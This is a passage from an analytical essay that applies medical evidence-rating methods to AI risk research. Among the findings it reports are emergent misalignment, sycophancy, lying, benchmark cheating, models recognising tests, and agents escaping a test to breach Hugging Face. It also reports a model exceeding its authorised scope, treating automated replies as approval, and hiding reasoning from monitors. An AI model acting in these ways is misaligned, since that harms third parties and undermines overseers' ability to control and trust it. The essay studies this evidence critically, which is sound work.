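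Among models tuned the same way, larger ones made a higher share of accurate claims, but tuning and prompting for persuasion usually lowered that share. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested six frontier models against people, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. The dose they varied was the amount of text, not the scale of the model. The AI wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its 4.1-point lead over specially coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the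 variation in persuasive effect. This gradient is observational, and persuaders who make many claims may also argue better.

Opinion measured right after a conversation is a surrogate for lasting influence. Among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### Professional work

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports an experiment in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did short professional tasks, either alone or with one of 13 randomly assigned models. A model release date one year later was associated with 8% less time per task (p ≈ 0.04), and a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with 6% less (p ≈ 0.31).

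Merali concludes that compute produced 56% of the yearly gain and better algorithms 44%. He multiplies the compute slope by the yearly growth in compute, about sixfold, to get a 4.8% saving, and credits algorithms with the rest of the 8.3% total. But the compute slope has a p-value of 0.31, so its interval is wide. By the usual approximation, compute's share could be anywhere from below zero to about 170%. Merali acknowledges that the split is uncertain. It probably also overstates compute's share, because the regression behind the compute slope leaves out release date and is therefore confounded by algorithmic progress.

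The quality results are more informative. Expert graders marked the work from 0 to 7. On tasks that needed no outside tools, models working alone gained about half a point for each tenfold increase in compute, and the best scored above 6. People averaged 3.52 without AI and about 4.35 with it, whichever model they had (p ≈ 0.85). Participants with the strongest models therefore handed in worse work than those models would have produced alone, although a grade of 5 would have doubled their pay.

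An experiment with translators gave a different result. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Merali (2024) had 300 professionals complete 1,800 translations with one of 13 models or none. A tenfold increase in model compute made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations, with gains four times larger for less skilled translators. Translators may find it easier than consultants to accept a good draft, but nobody has tested that.

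The gradient in what a model can do alone therefore may not carry over to what people do with it. For misuse, this would be reassuring only where a person has to stay involved, because the steeper gradient applies when the model does the whole job.

### Misbehaviour

Harm rises most clearly with model size in experiments where researchers deliberately damage a model and measure how far the damage spreads. Training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports the effect in 13 models. It correlated with model size (r = 0.67, p = 0.012), was near zero in the smallest models and was largest in DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. One mid-sized model, GPT-OSS-20B, moved in the opposite direction. The correlation depends on a few models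 above 200 billion parameters, which differ from the small ones in many ways besides size.

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) is better controlled, because it uses six sizes of one family, Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers repeatedly trained each model on its own outputs with a fixed cue added. This made the models comply with more harmful requests, and the increase grew steadily with size, reaching 64 and 65 points on two tests for the largest model. Part of this gradient comes from differences that existed before the experiment, since the small models already complied with more harmful requests and had less room to get worse.

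The same training can also be a different dose for different models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight models and finds that the two newest, both around 30 billion parameters, are the least susceptible, though the trend is not consistent. One model shifted negligibly, but the training method may have had little effect on it, and a reviewer can't tell that from genuine resistance using the final score alone.

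Results are mixed for behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into a model. Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is the best studied. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, cites earlier work in which larger models were more sycophantic. But in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025), larger models held out longer against a user who disagreed, and in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), larger models were less likely to change their answers to match a user's opinion. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) finds no significant trend by release date since 2024 (p = 0.136).

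Knowledge may confound these comparisons. A larger model can answer more factual questions correctly, which may make it less likely to defer on them, and accuracy did rise with size in the claim-framing experiments. Sycophancy might still rise with size in tests that don't depend on knowledge. Canale describes a preprint on one family of models that read images. Between 7 and 72 billion parameters, errors from relying on the wording instead of the picture fell from 27.5% to 4.7%, while sycophancy about the picture rose from 72.4% to 95.3%.

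Honesty and cheating show the same disorder:

- *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) finds that deception on harmless prompts tends to fall with size among open models. Newer versions were not reliably better. Qwen3 deceived less than Qwen2.5, but GPT-4.1 deceived more than GPT-4o.
- In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), about 83% of the models lied under pressure. Larger open models knew more facts but were not consistently more honest.
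- *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) runs each prompt ten times and counts a model as lying if it lies once. The correlation between honesty and compute was weaker on this measure than with a single run.
- *SpecBench* (2026) measures cheating on programming tasks by the gap between a model's scores on tests it can see and tests it can't. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though never zero.
- *EvilGenie* (2025) shows cheating falling with capability among Anthropic's reasoning models, but o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated more on ambiguous problems. Cheating may also have moved to harder tasks instead of declining.

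The last possibility deserves weight, given how much GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's long tasks.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures the shares of a model's errors that are random and systematic, rather than their frequency or severity. Errors became more random the longer a model reasoned, but the effect of model size depended on the experiment.

Canale, an independent researcher, measures how much corrective training it takes to bring a behaviour down to a fixed target. If that effort grows as N^α, where N is model size, then α below 1 means that the effort grows more slowly than the model. Across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, α was −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky stated dispositions. The largest model is 144 times the size of the smallest, so an α of 0.48 means it needs about 11 times the effort. For sycophancy the estimate was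 0.89, or 83 times the effort, but it was too uncertain to classify. A harm could therefore become more common as models grow while taking less effort to correct relative to model size. However, the slopes rose towards 1 at the larger sizes, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models.

### Recognising tests

Misbehaviour is harder to measure if larger models are better at telling tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), by Chaudhary and colleagues, reports that they are, fitting a power law across 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, repeated the analysis with more model sizes in some families and got a different result.

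Manek looked for a pattern in each model's internal activations that separates test prompts from real ones. A score of 0.5 means the separation is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. He also asked each model directly which kind of prompt it was reading.

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Internal score | Right when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.711 | 56% |
| | 1.5 | 0.791 | 49% |
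| | 3 | 0.792 | 48% |
| | 7 | 0.690 | 59% |
| | 14 | 0.754 | 62% |
| | 32 | 0.730 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.756 | 77% |
| | 9 | 0.660 | 61% |
| | 27 | 0.586 | 51% |

In Gemma 2, recognition falls with size on both measures. In Qwen 2.5 it rises and falls. The highest internal score, 0.873, came from a Llama model with only 1 billion parameters. With 400 prompts, chance moves the percentages by two or three points, too little to explain the fall in Gemma 2.

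Manek argues that Chaudhary and colleagues saw a smooth rise because they had only one or two sizes from most families. That would be ecological bias, as in the studies of eggs and heart failure. The criticism is only partly fair, since Chaudhary and colleagues tested five sizes of Gemma 3. A larger concern is that they excluded Qwen models for anomalous results, which they attributed to contamination. Manek checked for memorised test questions in two ways and found no sign of contamination. Leaving out a family because it breaks the pattern makes any gradient look more consistent than it is.

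None of these models is near the frontier, so the falling scores in Gemma 2 are no reason to expect that GPT-6 Astra fails to recognise tests.

### Jobs for young workers

The highest-stakes gradient uses a different dose, the degree to which AI could do an occupation's tasks. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. It found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed ones. It found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

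A shortfall of 19% is a ratio of 0.81, far from GRADE's threshold of 0.5 for a large effect. Treated as a relative risk, it has an E-value of about 1.8, so a fairly ordinary confounder could explain it. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think remote work is one. Most office jobs that AI can help with can be done from home, and managers may hesitate to hire beginners who won't have a colleague sitting beside them.

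Lambert and Schindler analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. When they estimated the effects of AI and remote work separately, a two-standard-deviation rise in exposure to either one predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they estimated both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often to a level they could not distinguish from zero.

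The blog post *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* reports a correlation of 0.77 between exposure to remote work and exposure to AI. It also reports that the junior share of hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT became public. Fortune (2026) puts the total fall at 8 to 11 points, so roughly half of it came too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Junior hiring also fell more in jobs like law, where exposure to remote work is stronger, than in jobs like reception work, where exposure to AI is stronger.

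This does not settle the matter in favour of remote work. When two causes are so closely linked, a joint estimate tends to attribute more of the effect to the one that is measured better. Suppose that AI were the only cause, that 30% of the variation in the AI exposure index were random noise, and that the remote work index had no error. The two indices would predict nearly equal falls when estimated separately, but in a joint estimate remote work would appear to have about twice the effect of AI. Lambert and Schindler reached the same conclusion using other exposure measures and actual adoption of remote work, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

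In the November 2025 version of their paper, when the estimate was 16%, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that the result held after they excluded technology firms and occupations that people can do remotely. The gap has also widened steadily since August 2025. Remote work spread suddenly in 2020, so its effect on the number of workers aged 22 to 25 should level off after about four years, once everyone in that age group has entered the job market under the new conditions. A gap still growing in 2026 fits AI somewhat better than remote work. Interest rates are a third possible explanation, which economists at Google favoured, according to Fortune.

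### Which gradients can raise a rating

The persuasion gradient has the strongest case for being rated up. A reviewer who treats the models' compute as not assigned by researchers would start at low certainty and could rate up to moderate, because the uniformly tuned models cover many doses, their tuning is constant and the number of claims they make is a plausible mechanism. That rating applies to opinions measured straight after a text conversation. For developer-tuned models, certainty would be very low, because tuning is a known confounder and the interval is compatible with no effect.

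A reviewer could also rate the evidence as moderate for the claim that the same harmful retraining does more damage to larger Qwen3 models. That rating would not extend to the claim that larger models are more dangerous as released, because the researchers caused the damage themselves.

For professional work, the evidence that more compute speeds people up should stay rated low. One experiment has a clear gradient and the other an uncertain one, and neither cleanly separates the effect of compute from that of newer methods. The evidence on sycophancy, dishonesty, cheating and test recognition doesn't qualify for rating up, because the direction of the gradient changes with the test or the family of models.

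The evidence that AI has cut jobs for young people also keeps its low rating. Remote work is a known confounder, and two capable teams with very large datasets disagree about whether it accounts for the result. More payroll records from the same occupations would not help much. Data from firms that adopted only AI or only remote work would be far more informative, because they would help separate the effects of the two.

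## Can one dramatic demonstration count as a large effect?

Most of the evidence that reviewers rate compares groups of people or models, but a demonstration usually involves a single case. For example, a researcher might report that an AI system broke into a network, but not what other systems did in the same situation. Doctors have long faced a similar problem when a colleague describes a patient who recovered remarkably after a new treatment.

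Reviewers usually rate such reports at very low certainty, because a case series includes only patients who received the treatment. Guyatt and colleagues explain that an unbiased estimate also needs untreated patients from the same period. Suppose 90 of 100 people with colds recover within two weeks of drinking a herbal tea. Nearly all would have recovered anyway, but the series includes nobody who went without the tea. Investigators sometimes use past patients as the comparison, for instance by comparing survival with a new cancer drug to published survival with older ones. They can't adjust for differences between the two sets of patients, so these comparisons almost always have a high risk of bias too.

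### When medicine needs no control group

Some treatments work so well that nobody thought a formal observational study worthwhile. Guyatt and colleagues' examples include insulin for diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood, and dialysis for terminal kidney failure. Before these treatments, patients with these conditions almost always did badly.

Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, tried to turn this intuition into a rule. They compare the effect of a treatment (the signal) with what would have happened without it (the noise). Their smallest example is one child with a plastic bead stuck in a nostril. The mother blocked the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came out within ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put through 720 periods of ten seconds.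 To avoid dividing by zero, Glasziou and colleagues credit the untreated time with half a success, which gives a rate ratio of

(1/1) / (0.5/720) = 1,440.

The chance of the bead coming out in the treated period by coincidence is about 1 in 720. They still expect 1,440 to be an overestimate, because people report successes more often than failures. Their search found one case series, in which the technique worked for 15 of 19 children, and they consider that enough to recommend it without a randomised trial.

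A port-wine stain, a birthmark that is stable after childhood, responds more slowly. If one has not changed for ten years and then fades within three months of laser treatment, the rate ratio is 80. Glasziou and colleagues suggest accepting an effect as real if the rate ratio is above 10 and the p-value is below 0.01. By the reasoning they used for the bead, the chance of a coincidence is about 1 in 40, or 0.025, so a single port-wine stain meets the first criterion but not the second. A second patient with the same history would be enough to meet both.

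The rule depends on predicting what would happen without treatment. Asthma and migraine come and go, so a patient may improve after taking anything. A treatment may also have a dramatic effect on only one condition. With sulphonamides, an early class of antibacterial drug, far more women survived severe infections after childbirth than doctors expected from experience, but researchers needed controlled trials to detect any effect on some other illnesses.

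For side effects, the proof is sometimes in the patient's body. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four kinds of drug reaction that one well-documented case can establish:

- a deposit made of the drug itself, such as a kidney stone composed of the diuretic triamterene
- an injury whose place or pattern points to the drug, such as a mouth ulcer from aspirin applied there
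- damage or dysfunction that a physical or chemical test can tie to the drug
- an infection with the same organism that the product contained

A stone containing only a little triamterene would not qualify, because the drug may have settled on a stone that was already there. Aronson and Hauben add that researchers need further studies to find out how often these reactions happen.

Core GRADE has a more generous rule for harms that only treated people can suffer. Nobody has a surgical complication without surgery, so reviewers know that the rate among untreated people is zero or very close to it. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of a study of more than 97,000 people who had an outpatient colonoscopy. Within 30 days, 0.85 per 1,000 were hospitalised with a perforated bowel and 1.64 per 1,000 with bleeding. Guyatt and colleagues consider these estimates as free of bias as those from rigorous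 randomised trials. The perforation rate corresponds to about 82 people, so, allowing for chance, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.7 and 1.05 per 1,000.

The colonoscopy study meets four conditions. The harm is known to be nearly absent without the exposure, it follows soon after the exposure, the mechanism is clear, and somebody counted how many people were exposed. A kidney stone made of triamterene meets only two of these, because such stones are nearly absent without the exposure and the mechanism is clear. That is enough to show what caused the stone. Without a count of the people exposed, nobody can say how common such stones are.

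### Three complete attacks in ten attempts

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to AISI's published run counts, six other models had made a total of 40 attempts with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, and none had finished. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, made ten of those attempts.

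Chance could produce a result of three successes against none. If the two models were equally good and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, the probability that all three belonged to Mythos Preview would be 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18, or 0.105. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts.

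| Comparison | One-sided exact p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 against 0 of 10 | 0.105 |
| 6 of 10 against 0 of 10 | 0.005 |
| 3 of 10 against 0 of 40 | 0.006 |

The last row combines the six earlier models into one group. Most of them were weaker than Opus 4.6, so this makes Mythos Preview's lead look more certain than it was.

These p-values concern whether one model is better than another. To show that Mythos Preview can finish the attack at all, one genuine completion is enough, since no system gets through 32 steps by luck. The result meets all four conditions: no earlier model had finished, the attack happens within a single run, AISI has a record of each step, and it counted the attempts. The main threat to this conclusion is a shortcut the testers left open by mistake. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so testers need to read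 the record of a first success before they announce it.

A reviewer could therefore have high certainty that Mythos Preview can complete this simulated attack. The evidence for other targets is much more indirect, and AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained access.

AISI also cites the newer checkpoint as evidence that later versions of one model can be much more capable. The rise from 3 to 6 completions is weak evidence of that, because two equally capable versions would show a rise at least that large by chance about 18% of the time. The results on Cooling Tower, a second simulated network, are better evidence. The April version never completed it, and the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

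Later results are less ambiguous. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, describes a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that were not cut short, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol made only three attempts, so that it and GPT-6.2 Astra had 15 runs between them, the probability that all three failures would fall to GPT-5.6 Sol by chance is 1 in 455.

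The consistency of these runs doesn't make them more realistic. In every run, a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI intended. Repeating the runs reduces the role of chance but doesn't correct that error.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had breached it. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

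The evidence that this happened is as good as evidence about one case can be. Only a company that runs AI agents can lose control of them, just as only surgical patients can have surgical complications, so the baseline is zero and no control group of companies without agents is needed. The victim found the breach and the developer traced it to its own system, much as doctors can trace an infection to a contaminated batch by matching the organism.

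The frequency is much harder to establish. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that, according to OpenAI, more than 1,000 agents were involved. METR, which investigated in August, counted about 1,200 agents, of which about 700 joined the attack. The agents influenced one another by exchanging messages, so the 58% that joined is not the chance that an agent will attack somebody. Similarly, if 700 guests at a wedding get food poisoning, epidemiologists record one outbreak, and they would need to know about other weddings to estimate the risk. Estimating the frequency of attacks would require knowing how many similar tests OpenAI ran, including those in which nothing went wrong.

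AISI had its own incident that month, and it published the total number of runs. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations. That is 8%, with a confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. AISI's technical paper, which Willison quotes on his weblog, counts 19 instances in 122 attempts, so some runs probably contained more than one. It also reports that the agents' attempts failed and that AISI knows of no real harm. The 8% is an average over several models, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of the actions, so its rate may well have been higher.

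Help Net Security also mentions later cases in which Claude models entered three organisations' systems during Anthropic's tests and an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government statistics portal. Incidents at several developers make it unlikely that the Hugging Face attack came from a fault peculiar to one test, but they don't show how common such attacks are. Incidents become public when a victim notices or a developer searches its records, so the public record omits undetected cases, which would raise the apparent rate, and uneventful runs, which would lower it.

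### 29.2% against 6.3%

AISI provided a comparison group in September 2026. It ran GPT-6 Astra and two older OpenAI models through simulated security tests and recorded how often each went beyond its instructions to complete a supply-chain attack, which compromises software that other people rely on. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, a relative risk of 4.6. GPT-5.5 never did, but it was run on a smaller set of tests. The tests involved no live systems, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such activity.

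A relative risk of 4.6 would justify rating observational evidence up one level. But here, as with scaling laws, the investigators assigned the exposure, since AISI chose which model ran in each simulation. The evidence that Astra completes more of these simulated attacks than Sol can therefore start at high certainty, and the size of the effect matters mainly for ruling out chance.

How well it does so depends on the number of runs, and press accounts gave only percentages. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48. The table shows how the uncertainty would shrink with more runs, assuming they were independent.

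| Runs per model | Attacks by Astra | Attacks by Sol | 95% confidence interval for the relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14 | 3 | 1.4 to 15 |
| 96 | 28 | 6 | 2.0 to 11 |
| 480 | 140 | 30 | 3.2 to 6.8 |

With 48 runs, AISI could be fairly sure that Astra's rate was higher, but not that it was at least twice as high. If the runs came from only a few scenarios, the true uncertainty would be greater than the table shows, because runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike.

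The rates also depend on the instructions. When AISI stated that anything not listed was out of scope, the behaviour fell substantially, although Astra still occasionally completed an attack, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. Part of the 29.2% may therefore reflect how Astra interprets a vague answer, and a reply of "no" might have produced a much lower figure. Vague instructions can't explain every case, since Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and went ahead anyway, according to Eastern Eye.

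Completing an attack also takes both willingness and skill. Suppose that Sol attempted an attack in 21% of runs and succeeded in 30% of those, while Astra attempted one in 32.5% and succeeded in 90%. The completion rates would be about 6.3% and 29.2%, as AISI found, but Astra would be only about 1.5 times as likely to try. The 4.6-fold difference in completion rates would be the right figure for assessing damage, while the 1.5-fold difference in attempts would be the right one for assessing whether Astra is worse at following instructions.

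OpenAI's own results go in the other direction. Its system card, the safety document that accompanied the model, describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and Astra is better than Sol at controlling its visible reasoning, which could lower its flag count if the monitor relied on that reasoning.

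But both results could be correct. Suppose 1 in 10,000 ordinary tasks puts a model in a situation like AISI's. OpenAI's simulation would then contain about five such tasks, and at AISI's rates Astra would complete one or two attacks and Sol probably none. That difference would be too small to notice among the other flags. Astra could be more careful than Sol in routine work and more dangerous in a rare situation, so a claim that one model is "safer" than another needs to specify in which situations.

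### Hidden attempts and staged scenes

AISI publishes many of its run counts, but a company that shows a video of its model doing something impressive may not reveal how many attempts it discarded. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, a team that tries 200 times has an 87% chance of at least one success. A viewer of the video can't tell that model from one that succeeds every time. In medicine, Glasziou and colleagues dealt with the same problem by looking for a series that included the children whose beads had not come out.

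Unreported attempts matter less when a demonstration shows a harm. One success in 200 attempts may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, and testers have to run many attempts to find rare misbehaviour. The mistake is to present the chosen run as typical.

AISI considers information from earlier incidents valuable for assessing how models behave, and a scenario modelled on a known failure is a sensible place to look for another. But because the scenario is staged, the failure rate it produces doesn't carry over to ordinary use. AISI adds that testers also need to find failures that no earlier model has shown, and considers how to do that an open question.

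AISI considers the main limitation of its 29.2% result to be that Astra may have recognised that it was in a simulation and behaved differently, which could have raised or lowered the rate. The July incidents reduce this worry a little because the agents took unsanctioned action against real targets, though AISI is unsure how far they realised that the targets were real.

### Possible and common

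People who publicise demonstrations often defend them by pointing out, correctly, that one case proves something is possible. Anyone who claimed in March 2026 that no AI model could complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network was wrong by the end of April, and more runs could not have made that claim true again. A single verified case is better for proving possibility than a large study with an average effect. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and the first successful run refuted that prediction too.

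However, a demonstration shows only what is possible under its own conditions. A model that took over a simulated network from inside it has not shown that it can get in from outside, and agents that escaped one test have not shown that they could escape a better-secured one. Each of those claims needs its own demonstration.

Nor does possibility say much about frequency. The table gives the rates that these cases support, with colonoscopy for comparison.

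| Outcome | Count | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perforation after colonoscopy | About 82 of 97,000 | 0.085% | 0.07% to 0.1% |
| Mythos Preview finishes The Last Ones (April) | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7% to 65% |
| Newer checkpoint finishes The Last Ones (May) | 6 of 10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra solves Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 100% | 74% to 100% |
| Agents act without authorisation in AISI's July tests | 10 of 122 | 8% | 4% to 15% |
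| OpenAI's agents attack an outside company as at Hugging Face | 1 of an unknown number of tests | Unknown | |

The intervals account only for chance. They show how much the rates could vary if the same testers ran the same models in the same set-up again, but real attackers or ordinary users would get different rates.

Sceptics sometimes treat the absence of major harm as evidence of safety. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes an argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet GPT-5.5's launch didn't lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to anyone who predicted disaster on release, but it is weak evidence about what the models can do, because developers put safeguards on public models and attackers may take time to learn a model's abilities. A low success rate can also add up to many successes over enough attempts.

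Medical regulators have often acted before anyone knew how common the adverse reactions were. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found that case reports were among the evidence for 71% of the withdrawals between 1953 and 2013. The share fell from 85% in the 1950s to 64% in the 1990s and 35% after 2000, so regulators seem to have relied more on formal studies over time. These figures don't show that the withdrawals were justified. Aronson and Hauben point out that researchers formally verify only a minority of the reactions first reported as anecdotes, so some useful drugs may have been withdrawn because of a coincidence.

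A regulator who withdraws a drug takes it from every patient it helps, whereas many precautions against AI attacks have much smaller downsides. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the Zero Energy result did not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He still urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to take offline any systems they can't patch. He acknowledged that none of this advice was new. It would protect organisations against human attackers even if AI attacks turned out to be rare.

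## How far can a trend be extended beyond the observed range?

Governments and developers often have to make decisions about AI models that nobody has built yet. A law can take years to write and bring into force, and a rule about when a developer must stop and add safeguards has to cover abilities that no model has shown. Because the data come from past models, these decisions usually depend on extending a trend.

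Rating up for a gradient doesn't justify extending the trend beyond the observed range, because a credible gradient supports estimates only between the doses that researchers have studied. In the studies of exercise and severe COVID-19, the benefit levels off at higher amounts of exercise, so a researcher who had data only on people exercising for up to 150 minutes a week would have wrongly predicted that it keeps growing.

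### Radiation at low doses

Radiation regulators have faced this problem for decades. Much of the evidence on radiation and cancer comes from survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, among whom cancer rose with the dose. Regulators mostly need to know about much smaller doses, such as those from a medical scan or a year's work in a nuclear plant. The linear no-threshold model extends the trend in a straight line from the high doses down to zero, so half the dose carries half the extra risk and no dose is entirely safe.

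Direct evidence at low doses is hard to get because, if the added risk is proportional to dose, a tenfold lower dose requires a study about 100 times larger. Suppose that 20% of people die of cancer anyway and that 1,000 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) adds 5 percentage points. Then 100 millisieverts adds 0.5 points, and 10 millisieverts, roughly one CT scan of the abdomen, adds 0.05. To have an 80% chance of detecting the excess, a study would need about 1,100 people in each group at 1,000 millisieverts, 100,000 at 100 and 10 million at 10. Confounding also becomes harder to exclude. If smoking adds 10 points to the risk, an exposed group with only half a percentage point more smokers than the comparison group would show the same excess as the scan.

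Defenders of the model point out that a single track of radiation can damage DNA, so even a tiny dose should carry some risk. They also cite large studies of nuclear workers who received many small doses over the years, in which cancer deaths rose with the total dose. Critics reply that cells repair most of this damage and may repair all of it below some dose. They doubt that the worker studies can exclude confounding when the excess in deaths is so small. They also object that the model does harm, because it can lead patients to refuse useful scans and authorities to evacuate people who would have been safer at home. The dispute continues in US policy, where a May 2025 executive order directed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its reliance on the model.

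A reviewer would rate down the evidence at 10 millisieverts for indirectness. A regulator could still adopt the straight line as a cautious assumption, but the model's usefulness to regulators doesn't make the evidence more certain.

Extrapolation is easier for radiation than for AI because the unknown range lies between two fixed points, one of which is zero, where an extra dose adds no risk by definition. If there is a threshold below which radiation adds no risk, the straight line overstates the risk of a scan by at most the 0.05 points it predicts. AI forecasts extend above the highest dose so far, with no fixed point at the upper end.

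### How GRADE treats a model's output

Health researchers also use models to predict outcomes they can't measure, such as the long-term effects of a screening programme. In *GRADE Guidelines 30*, which followed a 2017 workshop of modellers and GRADE methodologists, Brozek, Canelo-Aybar and colleagues explain how to rate such predictions. They recommend describing the ideal model for the question before looking at the available data, then judging how far the real model falls short of it.

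They agreed that all of GRADE's usual reasons for rating down apply to a model's output. Risk of bias depends on the credibility of the model and the certainty of its inputs. Indirectness can arise because the inputs don't suit the model or because the output doesn't suit the decision. The most useful rule for forecasts is that the certainty of the inputs as a whole can be no higher than that of the weakest input to which the output is sensitive. Modellers find out which inputs matter by varying them and seeing how much the output changes.

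Brozek and colleagues tentatively suggest that a dose-response gradient in a model's output might justify rating evidence up in some fields, such as environmental health, but they leave the detailed criteria to later work. Caution is warranted with trend forecasts because a modeller who assumes a smooth curve will always get a smooth gradient.

### Where METR's measurements end

METR estimates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its success rates on tasks of different lengths and finding the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In May 2026, METR added a notice to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes the results, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people 8 hours or less.

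A time horizon longer than the longest task tested is itself an extrapolation. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 80% of eight-hour tasks. Extending the type of curve METR fits to the point where success falls to 50% gives a horizon of 280 hours. If the model had succeeded on 75% of the eight-hour tasks instead, the horizon would be 64 hours. A difference of five percentage points, which a handful of tasks could produce, changes the estimate more than fourfold.

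In November METR released an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report, describes new tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

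Longer tasks extend the range METR can measure, but METR has to pay skilled people to attempt each one, and for some tasks it already relies on experts' estimates instead of measured times. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons are more sensitive because multiplying every human time by the same number shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. At one doubling every four months, a factor of 2.3 is worth about five months, which is tolerable in a forecast of several years. An error that grows with task length would be worse because it could also distort the doubling time. This could happen if, for example, METR's strongest testers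 attempted the hardest tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data.

### Many curves fit the same data

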